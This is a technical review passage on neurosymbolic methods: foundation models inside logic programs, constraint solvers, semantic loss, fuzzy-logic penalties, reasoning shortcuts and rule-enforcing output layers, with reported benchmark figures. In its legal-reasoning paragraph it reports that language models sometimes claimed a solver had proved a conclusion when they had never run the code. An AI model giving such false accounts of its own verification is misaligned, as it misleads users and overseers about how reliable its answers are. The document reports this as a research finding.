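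*Relational Programming with Foundation Models* (Li, Huang et al., 2024) introduces Vieira, a programming language that treats each foundation model as a relation in a logic program. For CLEVR, the model OWL-ViT finds the objects in an image. Another model, CLIP, compares each object with phrases such as "a cube shaped object" and gives a probability for each shape, colour and material. Ordinary rules calculate each object's size and position from its bounding box. GPT-4, given a few sample translations, turns the question into a query, and further rules evaluate it. The program is 178 lines long, including 45 lines of prompts.

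The system answered only 46.3% of 480 sampled questions correctly. A neural model without CLEVR training answered 24.1% correctly, so the program helped, but the networks that turned images and text into symbols were weak. OWL-ViT's confidence scores for its CLEVR detections were so low that Li and colleagues replaced all its probabilities with 1.

The networks that turn images into symbols soon improved. Stein and colleagues had one model describe the objects in each CLEVR picture and passed the description to a reasoning program. Accuracy rose from 25% with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 65% with 7 billion parameters and 90% with 72 billion. They also compared prompted systems with trained ones and found that neither kind was better on every task.

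The method also works for text, but the gains depend on the problem. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, several people swap objects repeatedly and the system has to say who ends up with what. GPT-4 was right 30% of the time when it answered directly, 84% when it reasoned step by step, and 100% when it only extracted the swaps and a program tracked them. On grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 with a program scored 90.6%, slightly below the 92% it scored with its own step-by-step reasoning. Tracking the swaps takes many steps, but they are mechanical, and the swaps are easy to extract. In the arithmetic problems, most of the difficulty is working out which calculation to do, and the language model still has to do that.

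People wrote the reasoning rules in all these examples. *ViperGPT* (2023) instead describes a system in which a language model writes a new Python program for each question. The program calls vision models to find objects or estimate depth. According to *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024), the system's performance depends heavily on examples that people wrote for each dataset. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) addresses a related task, finding the rule that separates two groups of pictures. A vision-language model supplies the symbols, and a symbolic search looks for a short program that fits them. This method outperformed the same models working alone on several kinds of test.

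Stein and colleagues think the main remaining problem is choosing the symbols and program. They show that ChatGPT wrote faulty code for a CLEVR question in May 2025, but this is weak evidence about current models.

### Writing constraints for a solver

A language model can also leave the method of solution to a solver and state only what the solution must satisfy. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, did this with Z3, a widely used constraint solver. Take a small problem: Ann and Bo have three apples between them, and Ann has one more than Bo. How many does Ann have? The language model writes:

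a + b = 3
a − b = 1
solve for a

The solver returns 2. If the constraints match the problem, the answer has to be correct.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on word problems that involve several equations, using an OpenAI code model from that period. The method scored 69.4%, compared with 46.5% when the model reasoned in words and 43.4% when it wrote a step-by-step program. When the model wrote the constraints and then solved them itself in words, it scored 54.5%. Stating the problem formally therefore helped somewhat even without a solver, and the solver added about 15 percentage points.

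A solver can also detect some bad translations. If the model omits the second equation, many values of a are possible, and the solver reports that the problem is ambiguous. If two constraints contradict each other, it reports that no solution exists. But if the model writes b − a = 1 by mistake, there is exactly one solution, and the solver returns 1 without warning.

Such silent errors were common. On the equation problems, 10% of attempts ended in a warning or a failure to run and 20.6% in a wrong answer, so the system missed about two thirds of its failures. On CLUTRR, a set of stories about family relationships, it caught about three quarters, perhaps because family facts constrain one another tightly and a mistake more often leads to a contradiction.

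### Tracing a wrong answer to one symbol

Stein and colleagues give an example of how the symbols help with debugging. A CLEVR picture contains a green cylinder and a yellow metal cube of the same size, and the question is what the cylinder is made of. The correct answer is metal, but a system that used Gemini 2.0 Flash as its reader answered "rubber". The extracted symbols showed that Gemini had labelled the cylinder as rubber, an understandable mistake because the material was hard to see. A user could correct that label and run the program again, whereas there would have been no label to inspect if Gemini had answered the question directly.

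The Concept Learner made a similar mistake with a different result. When asked about a big box to the left of a blue metal cylinder, it stopped at the first step and reported that no such cylinder existed. Its description of the scene included a blue cylinder but listed it as rubber.

In both cases something had visibly gone wrong, which gave people a reason to look. Mao and colleagues also show a photograph in which the system located a dish instead of a cake but still answered the question about the cake correctly. Someone would have found that error only by checking the trace even though the answer was correct.

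### Missing words

A program can only reason about the concepts in its vocabulary. Vieira's CLEVR program gives CLIP three shape names to choose from, so CLIP would have to label a cone as a cube, a cylinder or a sphere. Adding "cone" to the list is easy, but a trained system needs examples of a new concept. The Concept Learner learned purple from 100 extra pictures and then correctly answered 93.9% of questions about scenes with purple objects.

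Sometimes the vocabulary includes features that the image doesn't show. Stein and colleagues tested a program that identifies plants by the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. When ten people judged texture labels from the photographs, agreement was barely above chance. A better network wouldn't solve this problem, because the photographs don't reliably show texture.

### Mistranslated questions

Researchers call the translation of ordinary language into logic "autoformalisation", and *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes two ways it fails. Some translations don't run, and others run but mean the wrong thing, like the reversed subtraction in the apple problem.

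*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists typical errors of the second sort. A model may turn "if P then Q" into "if Q then P", confuse "all" with "some", or drop a "not". In longer problems it may also leave out a premise or invent one. *NL2AGBench* (2026) describes a case in AlphaGeometry's input language, where the command `r_triangle a b c` creates a triangle with its right angle at A. One translation used this command but set the goal as proving that the right angle was at B. The syntax was valid, but the statement was false, and AlphaGeometry kept working on it until the program froze.

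In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports both kinds of failure. Claude wrote the best solver code of the models tested, but still made errors in about a quarter of cases. Most were type mismatches, which are easy to detect. More seriously, models sometimes presented a conclusion as proved or disproved by the solver when they hadn't run the code. Running it gave "neutral". The apparent proof was only the model's informal opinion, so the surrounding software should run the solver itself and record the result. The study also found cases where the solver reached the right conclusion but the model's reasoning in words did not.

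One proposed safeguard is to translate the sentence twice, using different methods. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a solver to check whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to any of the readings that a rule-based linguistic analysis allows. Formulas that match none of the readings don't reach the reasoning stage. This should catch a reversed "if" or a lost "not", provided that the linguistic analysis is correct.

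### Programs that don't cover the case

A program can fail even when the network gives it the right symbols. In one CLUTRR story, Gemini extracted the family relationships correctly, but Stein and colleagues' program couldn't derive the answer from them. Ye and colleagues note that the solver Z3 can also be slow on nonlinear arithmetic and on statements about "all" or "some" objects, and that some problems are hard to express in its logic.

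Hand-written rules can also be too crude. Vieira's CLEVR program labels an object large if its box covers more than a fixed area of the picture, so a small block close to the camera could count as large. It also keeps no more than ten objects, which is enough for CLEVR but not for a crowded shelf. A reader can find and change both limits in the program, but it is much harder to find out why CLIP labels a metal cylinder as rubber.

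## Reasoning for learning: logical rules in the training loss

AlphaProof and Vieira run a symbolic program every time someone uses them. Engineers can instead apply rules only during training, so the trained network answers without a symbolic program. They turn each rule into a number that measures how badly the network's outputs break it, and add that number to the loss.

Suppose the rule is that a traffic light is never red and green at once, and a network gives the same light a probability of 0.6 for "red" and 0.9 for "green". A simple penalty is the product of the two probabilities, 0.54, which would be zero if either probability were zero. The penalty's slope is 0.9 with respect to "red" and 0.6 with respect to "green", so gradient descent lowers both probabilities, but "red" faster. Van Krieken (2024) uses a similar example in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* to explain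 how a rule can improve a network's symbols without labels for them.

### The weight on the penalty

The total loss is the task loss plus the penalty multiplied by its weight, μ. The penalty doesn't require labels, so the model can also train on unlabelled images, using the penalty alone. This is the method's main attraction, since unlabelled data are easy to obtain.

The rule has no effect on training when μ is zero, but a very large μ may make the network less accurate. For example, the network could avoid the traffic-light penalty entirely by never predicting "red". Designers have to find a good value by trial and error. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, repeated the whole training for a range of μ values up to 10. The best value ranged from 0.4 to 10, depending on the data and the penalty formula. They consider this search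 too computationally demanding for real applications, and shorter trial runs didn't reliably predict the best value for a full one.

### Deriving the semantic loss

The traffic-light penalty was an ad hoc choice. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived a penalty that works for any formula about true-or-false outputs. It treats each output as the probability of heads on a separate coin, and asks how likely the tosses are to satisfy the formula. The derivation has three steps:

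1. If the formula is just "X is true", the loss is −log p, the same as for an ordinary label. "X is false" costs −log(1 − p).
2. If the formula fixes every output, the separate losses add up. "X₁ is true, and X₂ and X₃ are false" therefore costs −log[p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)], because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities.
3. Most formulas allow several such assignments. Only one assignment can occur at a time, so their probabilities add up before one takes the logarithm.

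This gives the general definition:

semantic loss = −log (sum of the probabilities of all assignments that satisfy the formula)

Xu and colleagues proved that their loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies all their axioms. One axiom is that a stricter formula never has a lower loss than a looser one, so logically equivalent formulas always have the same loss.

In ordinary classification, exactly one class is correct. Suppose there are three classes and the network's outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

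| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first is true | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Only the second is true | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Only the third is true | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Exactly one is true | Sum | 0.582 |

The semantic loss is −log 0.582, or about 0.54. It is positive even though the three outputs add up to one, because it treats each output as a separate coin flip, and the flips can give two heads or none. At maximum uncertainty, with one third for each class, the loss would be 0.81.

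Raising the first output makes the rule more likely to hold, and raising either of the others makes it less likely. Training on this penalty therefore makes the network more confident in the class it already ranks highest, even if that class is wrong. Outputs of 0, 1 and 0 satisfy the rule and incur no penalty whichever class is correct, so the labelled examples have to make the network's initial predictions better than chance.

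The sum is hard to compute because a formula about 24 outputs has almost 17 million possible assignments. Adding up such probabilities is called weighted model counting, and Xu and colleagues do it by compiling the formula into a circuit before training. Compiling rearranges the formula so that replacing each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition gives the correct probability. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some formulas a reasonably small circuit is very hard to find.

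### What the semantic loss adds

Xu and colleagues first tested the exactly-one rule with few labels. They kept the labels on only 100 MNIST training images and added the semantic loss with a weight of only 0.005. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing, it rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it rose from 77.1% to 81.8% with 4,000 labels, though that figure comes from a single run. When every training image had a label, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

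These gains are large for a rule that contains no information about digits or clothes. They come mainly from pushing the network to make confident predictions on unlabelled images, which doesn't require logic. Xu and colleagues also tried an older penalty that discourages uncertain predictions, and it reached 96.3% on MNIST.

Their experiments with more complicated rules are a better test of the logic. In one, a network received a small grid with some connections missing and had to mark the connections on the shortest path between two points. In the other, a network received a person's ranking of six types of sushi and had to predict how they ranked four more. The rules required a connected path between the two points in the first task and a complete ranking in the second. All the training examples had labels.

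| Measure | Paths: no rule | Paths: with rule | Sushi: no rule | Sushi: with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output satisfies the rule | 7.0% | 69.9% | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Whole output is correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Individual parts are correct | 85.9% | 83.1% | 75.8% | 72.4% |

The rule made the parts of an answer fit together more often, but each part was slightly less accurate. About 30% of the paths still broke the rule, and most of the valid ones were not the shortest path. Xu and colleagues deliberately used simple networks, so the gain may not be the same size in stronger ones.

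### Turning rules into fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic avoids the counting problem. It gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1, and replaces "and", "or" and "if" with simple arithmetic. There are many versions. In the table, a and b are the truth values of A and B:

| Formula | Product logic | Gödel logic | Łukasiewicz logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| A and B | a × b | the smaller of a and b | a + b − 1, but at least 0 |
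| A or B | a + b − ab | the larger of a and b | a + b, but at most 1 |
| if A then B | 1 − a + ab | the larger of 1 − a and b | 1 − a + b, but at most 1 |

When a and b are 0 or 1, all three columns agree with ordinary logic. The last row defines "if A then B" as "not A, or B", though other definitions exist. The penalty is usually one minus the formula's truth value.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) uses a picture of a chair to show how such a penalty corrects a network. The rule is that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the first object being a chair and 0.95 to the second object being part of it. For the second object, it assigns 0.5 to "cushion" and 0.1 to "armrest".

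In product logic, the "if" half of the rule scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the "then" half scores 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55. The whole rule scores about 0.62, so the penalty is 0.38. Gradient descent mostly raises the score for "cushion", but it also raises "armrest" and lowers "chair", since the rule doesn't apply to things that aren't chairs. In Gödel logic, the rule scores 0.5 and gradient descent changes only the "cushion" score. In Łukasiewicz logic, the rule scores 0.75.

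Van Krieken and colleagues place two well-known systems in this family. Semantic-based regularisation adds fuzzy-logic penalties to an ordinary loss. Logic Tensor Networks represent each object as a list of numbers and each property, such as "chair", as a network that turns the list into a truth value. Training adjusts the weights to make all the rules and labelled facts together as true as possible.

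DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics", uses a different scale, on which 0 means true and larger numbers mean worse violations. The statement "x is at most y" has a penalty of x − y if x is larger, and 0 otherwise. "And" adds the penalties and "or" multiplies them. Suppose an output should be either at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and the network gives 0.7. The output misses the first target by 0.65 and the second by 0.25, so the penalty is 0.65 × 0.25, or about 0.16.

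Comparisons like these are useful for rules about a network's general behaviour. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of robustness, which means a tiny change to an input should change the output only slightly. This rule covers infinitely many inputs, so training can only check a sample of them or search for ones that break the rule.

### When equivalent rules get different penalties

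"A" and "A and A" mean the same thing, but product logic and Łukasiewicz logic can score them differently. If A has a truth value of 0.6, "A and A" scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in product logic and 0.2 in Łukasiewicz logic. Product logic also penalises "A or not A", which can't be false, by scoring it 0.76 instead of 1. The semantic loss has neither problem, because it depends only on which assignments satisfy the formula.

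A rule's wording can therefore decide whether the penalty works at all. Suppose we write "exactly one of three outputs is true" as "at least one is true, and no two are both true". With outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Łukasiewicz logic gives "at least one is true" a score of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1. "No two are both true" means that at least one output in each pair is false. For the first pair, the score is 0.3 + 0.8, capped at 1, and the other two pairs also score 1. Any three outputs that add up to 1 get the same perfect score, so their penalty is always zero. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with two fuzzy versions of the rule. One always equalled 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither was useful for training.

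Gödel logic gives "A and A" the right value, but it learns less from each example. As Flinkow and colleagues point out, it gives "0.1 and 1.0" the same score as "0.1 and 0.2", so improving the better half earns nothing. No definition of "and" avoids every problem. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, cite a proof that three desirable properties can't all hold together:

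- "A and A" has the same value as "A".
- Improving either half of an "and" improves the whole.
- The grouping of a longer "and" makes no difference.

Designers usually choose fuzzy operators that train well over ones that obey the usual laws of logic. Van Krieken and colleagues found many common operators highly unsuitable for training, and they got their best results from combinations that break those laws. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports that, on MNIST addition, networks trained only on sums classified 91.7% of individual digits correctly with product logic, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz logic and 82.9% with Gödel logic.

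### Obeying the rule and getting the answer right

Flinkow and colleagues compared DL2 with several fuzzy logics, using reduced training sets in which 10% of the labels were wrong. For CIFAR-10, the rules covered similarities between classes. For example, if a picture is fairly likely to show a car, "truck" should get a higher probability than "dog". The rules for Fashion-MNIST were similar. These are the results for DL2 and for the "if" formulas in the table of fuzzy logics:

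| Penalty | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: rule satisfied | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 48.7% | 77.6% | 84.3% |
| DL2 | 78.6% | 52.2% | 77.9% | 89.2% |
| Product | 79.1% | 80.5% | 76.8% | 92.6% |
| Gödel | 78.8% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 80.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 76.1% | 87.8% | 64.6% | 97.3% |

Most penalties made the networks obey the rules more often but rarely made them more accurate. Flinkow and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, which is true of most results but not of Łukasiewicz logic on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy fell by 13 points. They suggest that the rules may not contain knowledge that helps with classification. This seems likely, since knowing that cars resemble trucks doesn't help much in telling them apart. The ranking of the logics is less certain, because each result also depends on the choice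 of μ.

Accuracy can also improve while compliance gets worse, or the reverse, so papers need to report both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, trained networks to read handwritten formulas with labels for only 2% of the training data. The rule was that two operators, such as + and ×, can't stand next to each other. DL2 raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.9%, but the share of outputs that satisfied the rule fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. DL2 had the opposite effect on a task of predicting distances in a network of roads or similar connections, where compliance rose from 43.9% to 65.3% but the average squared error rose from 8.9 to 14.2.

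### Satisfying a rule trivially

The rule "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a network can avoid a penalty by predicting that A is false, without learning anything about B.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the digits 6 and 9. They removed the labels from every 6 in the MNIST training set and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can already recognise a 9, so it should be able to learn to recognise a 6 from the rule. But it can also satisfy the rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9.

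The slopes show why training favours this escape. Suppose that for an image of a 6, the network gives "9 when rotated" a value of 0.7 and "6" a value of 0.02. In product logic, the penalty pushes the first value down with a strength of 0.98 and the second up with a strength of 0.7. The upward push always equals the first value, so it weakens as that value falls. The ordinary loss also keeps pushing "6" down, because no labelled image is a 6.

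Takemura and Inoue repeated the test in 2026 with other methods. Both groups measured how often the networks avoided the answer "9" for a rotated 6, and how often they recognised the upright 6:

| Method | Tested by | Rotated 6 not classified as 9 | Upright 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Li and colleagues | 27.4% | 0% |
| DL2 | Li and colleagues | 91.3% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | Li and colleagues | 97.0% | 0% |
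| Semantic loss | Takemura and Inoue | 100% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Takemura and Inoue | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Li and colleagues' method | Li and colleagues | 49.7% | 97.7% |
| Li and colleagues' method | Takemura and Inoue | 96.9% | 0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | Takemura and Inoue | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The DL2 network still classified 89.3% of all test digits correctly. Sixes make up about a tenth of the test set, so it must have recognised nearly all the real nines. It had learned to tell an upside-down 6 from a 9, which is harder than what the designers wanted and not useful for their purpose.

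Li and colleagues' method gives a weight to each way of satisfying a rule. Here the two ways are "the rotated image is not a 9" and "the image is a 6". Training adjusts these weights along with the network, so different images can satisfy the rule in different ways. The method also removes μ. It worked very well in their test but failed completely in Takemura and Inoue's, which used fewer training images and only five passes through them. Neither paper explains the difference.

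Takemura and Inoue encode the rules as a matrix, which they say forces the network to give definite answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since NeurASP, another system with similarly explicit rules, recognised no sixes. When Takemura and Inoue hid the nines instead, their method recognised only 65.6% of them. For now, the safest check is to test the hidden class directly, because a high compliance score doesn't show how the network satisfies the rule.

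### Teaching a network with a rule-following copy

In rule distillation, the rule changes the answers that a network learns to imitate. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, call the network the student. At each step of training, the program takes the student's predictions and shifts them towards answers that satisfy the rules. The shifted predictions are the teacher:

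teacher's probability ∝ student's probability × exp(−C × violation)

C sets how strictly the teacher follows the rules. The student then trains on a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. The labels have more weight at the start, when the student's predictions are still poor, and the teacher's probabilities have more weight later.

The standard example is a film review sentence of the form "A but B", such as "the acting is fine, but the plot is a mess". Under the rule, the whole sentence has the same sentiment as the part after "but". *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) writes this as two formulas, one for positive sentences and one for negative ones. Suppose the student gives the whole sentence a 0.6 probability of being positive, but gives the second clause only 0.1. Calling the sentence positive violates the rule by 0.9, and calling it negative violates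 it by 0.1. With C = 2, the teacher's probability for "positive" is about 0.23, and the student moves from 0.6 towards that value.

The evidence that this helps is weak. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program can differ by more than the effect of the rule. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) averaged over many more runs than earlier work and found the distillation ineffective. Word representations from ELMo, a network already trained on a large amount of text, did significantly better without any rule. The paper's analysis suggests that ELMo had already learned the "but" pattern by itself. Current language models train on far more text, so simple rules about language probably add even less.

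### Borrowing from related categories

Knowledge about how categories relate, such as "a zebra is a kind of horse-like animal", doesn't work well as a penalty. Engineers can instead pass it to an image classifier through a knowledge graph, as in DGP and KGTN, two systems that Yu and colleagues list.

An image classifier usually ends with a list of weights for each category and scores the category by how well those weights match the image's features. Ordinary training can't produce the weights for "zebra" if there are no labelled zebras, but a graph neural network can estimate them from the weights of connected categories, such as "horse". It learns to do this from categories with plenty of examples, where its estimates can be compared with the correct weights.

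The graph provides a sensible starting point, but it doesn't rule out any answer. The method also depends on the graph's links matching visual similarity, which they don't always do. For example, a whale is a mammal but looks more like a fish.

### What remains after training

After training, the engineer can discard the penalty, leaving an ordinary network with no explicit statement of the rule. With rule distillation, engineers can keep applying the teacher's correction when the system is in use. Hu and colleagues report that the teacher generally performs better than the student, which suggests that the student doesn't fully learn the rule.

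Flinkow and colleagues list this as a limitation of all such penalties. The trained network can't use the rule to check its predictions, and nothing guarantees that it will satisfy the rule on a new input. An engineer could still run the rule as a separate program on the network's outputs. In Xu and colleagues' path experiment, that program would reject about 30% of the answers but wouldn't supply better ones. Satisfying the rules on every input requires a constraint that stays in place after training. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues describe one in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, an output layer that guarantees every prediction satisfies the rules.

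## Output layers and shields that enforce rules

A network trained with a penalty can still break the rule on a new image because, as *Position* (2026) argues, networks learn statistical regularities rather than logical necessities. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A penalty encourages compliance but lets the network trade the rule off against other goals. Enforcement needs an explicit step that checks, restricts, repairs or rejects the network's outputs.

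### How often networks break simple driving rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measured the problem on 22 driving videos. Each road user or traffic light has a box around it, and the network chooses the box's labels from a list of 41, such as "pedestrian", "turn left" and "green traffic light". The researchers wrote 243 rules by hand, keeping only rules that all the correct labels satisfied. Most of them forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green on the same traffic light. The 41 labels have about 2.2 trillion possible combinations, of which the rules allow about 5 million.

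Six networks trained without the rules broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions. This figure probably overstates how often the networks contradicted themselves, because two of the rules require labels to be present. A prediction with no labels breaks both, and the typical prediction broke about two rules. But all six networks sometimes labeled a light both red and green. Fuzzy-logic penalties in the loss often improved accuracy but didn't significantly reduce the number of rule-breaking predictions.

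Giunchiglia and colleagues then used a constraint solver to repair each prediction, which took about a millisecond at most. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell for all six networks. For example, suppose a network gives a light 0.6 for "red" and 0.9 for "green", and reports every label above 0.5. Removing either label satisfies the rule, so a solver that only counts changes may remove the wrong one. A better version applies a larger penalty for changing a label when the network is confident and usually right about that label. If the network is equally reliable on both colours, removing "red" has the smaller penalty, so the solver keeps "green". This version never lowered accuracy but barely raised it.

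Without the rules, the best network scored 30.8 out of 100 for detecting and labelling objects. It scored 31.8 with a Łukasiewicz penalty, 30.8 with the weighted repair, and 31.8 with both. The penalty therefore improved accuracy, while the repair made the outputs follow the rules.

### Giving forbidden combinations zero probability

The semantic probabilistic layer of Ahmed and colleagues builds the rule into the network's last layer. It calculates the probability of a complete set of labels as follows:

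p(labels | image) = q(labels | image) × c(labels) / Z

Here q is the probability before the rule applies, and c is 1 if the labels satisfy the rule and 0 if they don't. Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. With 0.6 for "red" and 0.9 for "green", and with the two outputs treated as independent, the calculation is short:

| Combination | Before the layer | Permitted? | After the layer |
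|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | No | 0 |
| Green only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Yes | 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78 |
| Red only | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | Yes | 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | Yes | 0.04 / 0.46 = 0.09 |

Z is 0.46, and the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this same number. Unlike the loss, the layer still applies after training, so no input can produce "red and green".

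The layer can represent labels that tend to occur together by mixing several sets of independent outputs. As with the semantic loss, a program first compiles the rules into a circuit. In the general design, the time to compute Z grows with the size of that circuit multiplied by the size of the circuit for q.

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the path and sushi experiments of Xu and colleagues, and added a harder task with maps from the video game Warcraft II. The network sees a map of 12 by 12 squares, where some terrain is more difficult to cross, and has to mark the easiest route between two corners.

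| Measure | Task | No rule | Semantic loss | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output satisfies the rule | Paths | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% |
| | Sushi | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% |
| | Warcraft | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% |
| Whole output is correct | Paths | 5.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| | Sushi | 1.0% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| | Warcraft | 55.0% | 59.4% | 78.2% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, so the real test is accuracy. The layer gave the most correct answers on all three tasks. On Warcraft, the share of correct individual labels fell slightly, from 97.7% to 96.3%. A valid route that goes a different way round an obstacle is marked wrong on many squares, even if it is almost as easy to travel.

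### Adjusting the outputs in order

*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues) describes a layer that changes the outputs directly. It takes them in a fixed order and moves each one into the range that the rules allow, given the outputs it has already set. For the traffic light, the second colour can be at most one minus the first. If "green" comes first, it stays at 0.9 and "red" falls from 0.6 to 0.1. If "red" comes first, it stays at 0.6 and "green" falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so the system reports a red light. Both results obey the rule, but the second discards the stronger evidence. The training loss takes the layer into account, so the network can learn to compensate.

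*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) offers layers of this kind as a software package. The user writes the rules in a text file, one per line, in a form equivalent to "not TrafficLight or not Red or not Green". The layer can be part of the network during training or correct the outputs of a finished model that the user cannot access. On ROAD-R, training with the layer raised the average score from 28.8 to 30.3.

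A more controlled test was less favourable. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated artificial tasks with 15 yes-or-no outputs and random rules. They compared CCN+ with a solver that finds the nearest valid output, and with a network that knew nothing of the rules but predicted each output in light of the earlier ones:

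| Rules | Violations: plain network | Violations: sequential network | Accuracy change: CCN+ | Accuracy change: solver | Accuracy change: sequential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately tight | 10.5% | 1.1% | +1.0% | +3.9% | +7.5% |
| Very tight | 4.0% | 0.0% | −1.6% | +1.6% | +3.1% |

Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that CCN+ does worse than the solver because it corrects outputs one by one instead of looking for the best overall correction. The sequential network learned most of the rules from the data, which weakens the case for adding rules mainly to improve accuracy. But it doesn't guarantee that its outputs follow the rules, and Buleshnyi and colleagues propose adding the solver to it. The solver's gain also shrank with more training data, from 6.1% with 400 examples to 1.7% with 16,000.

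### The cost of exact enforcement

Exact methods have usually been too slow for large problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer meant to fix this. The layer handles variables with several possible values, such as a traffic light's colour, and sets them one at a time, in order. If the network's highest-scoring value is still possible, the layer keeps it. Otherwise, it chooses the highest-scoring permitted value and changes the probabilities just enough to make that value the most likely. For example, if the network gives red 0.5, amber 0.3 and green 0.2, but the rules exclude red, red and amber both move to about 0.4, with amber slightly ahead.

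Before training, a program works through the rules to make sure that no early choice can leave a later variable without a permitted value. In the worst case, this preparation takes exponential time. The layer also never revisits a choice, so its answer is valid but not always the most probable valid answer.

Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on Warcraft maps of two sizes, with a limit of five seconds per training example:

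| Method | 12 × 12: valid route | 12 × 12: cheapest route | 30 × 30: valid route | 30 × 30: cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | Timed out | Timed out |
| CASPER, training and use | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER, use only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER, training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |

The last two rows separate the effect of training with a rule from the effect of enforcing it. Adding the layer to a trained network gave nearly all the benefit, and removing it after training eliminated nearly all of that benefit. On the large maps, about 88% of the routes were valid but not optimal, which shows that guaranteeing valid routes may do little to ensure good ones.

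The semantic probabilistic layer timed out even on the small maps, which Ahmed and colleagues had handled. Konathala and colleagues wrote the path rule differently, as a step-by-step walk that may revisit squares, and removed any loops before scoring. The way a designer writes a rule can determine whether an exact method is usable, so this comparison doesn't show that the older layer is always slower.

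They also timed one pass through the training data for a task that involves adding handwritten digits. With two digits, CASPER took 1.5 seconds, the semantic probabilistic layer 4.1 and CCN+ 26.9. At 16 digits, the two older layers timed out. CASPER could still handle 1,024 digits, at 240 seconds per pass. CTSketch, an approximate method without a guarantee, took about the same time.

Rules about continuous quantities, such as a limit on a robot's speed, need different mathematics. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) corrects the output in repeated small steps until it satisfies the rules. It guarantees this only under certain mathematical conditions, and only to within a tolerance that the designer chooses.

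### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. A penalty for dangerous actions is a poor safeguard, because the agent may have to cause an accident to learn to avoid one. An alternative is a shield, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment.

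Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to compute one. The designer supplies a model of the environment, which lists the possible states, the actions and the probability of each result. The model can leave out everything that has no bearing on safety. A program then calculates the risk of every action in every state:

risk of an action = sum over next states of (probability of that state × lowest achievable probability of an accident from there)

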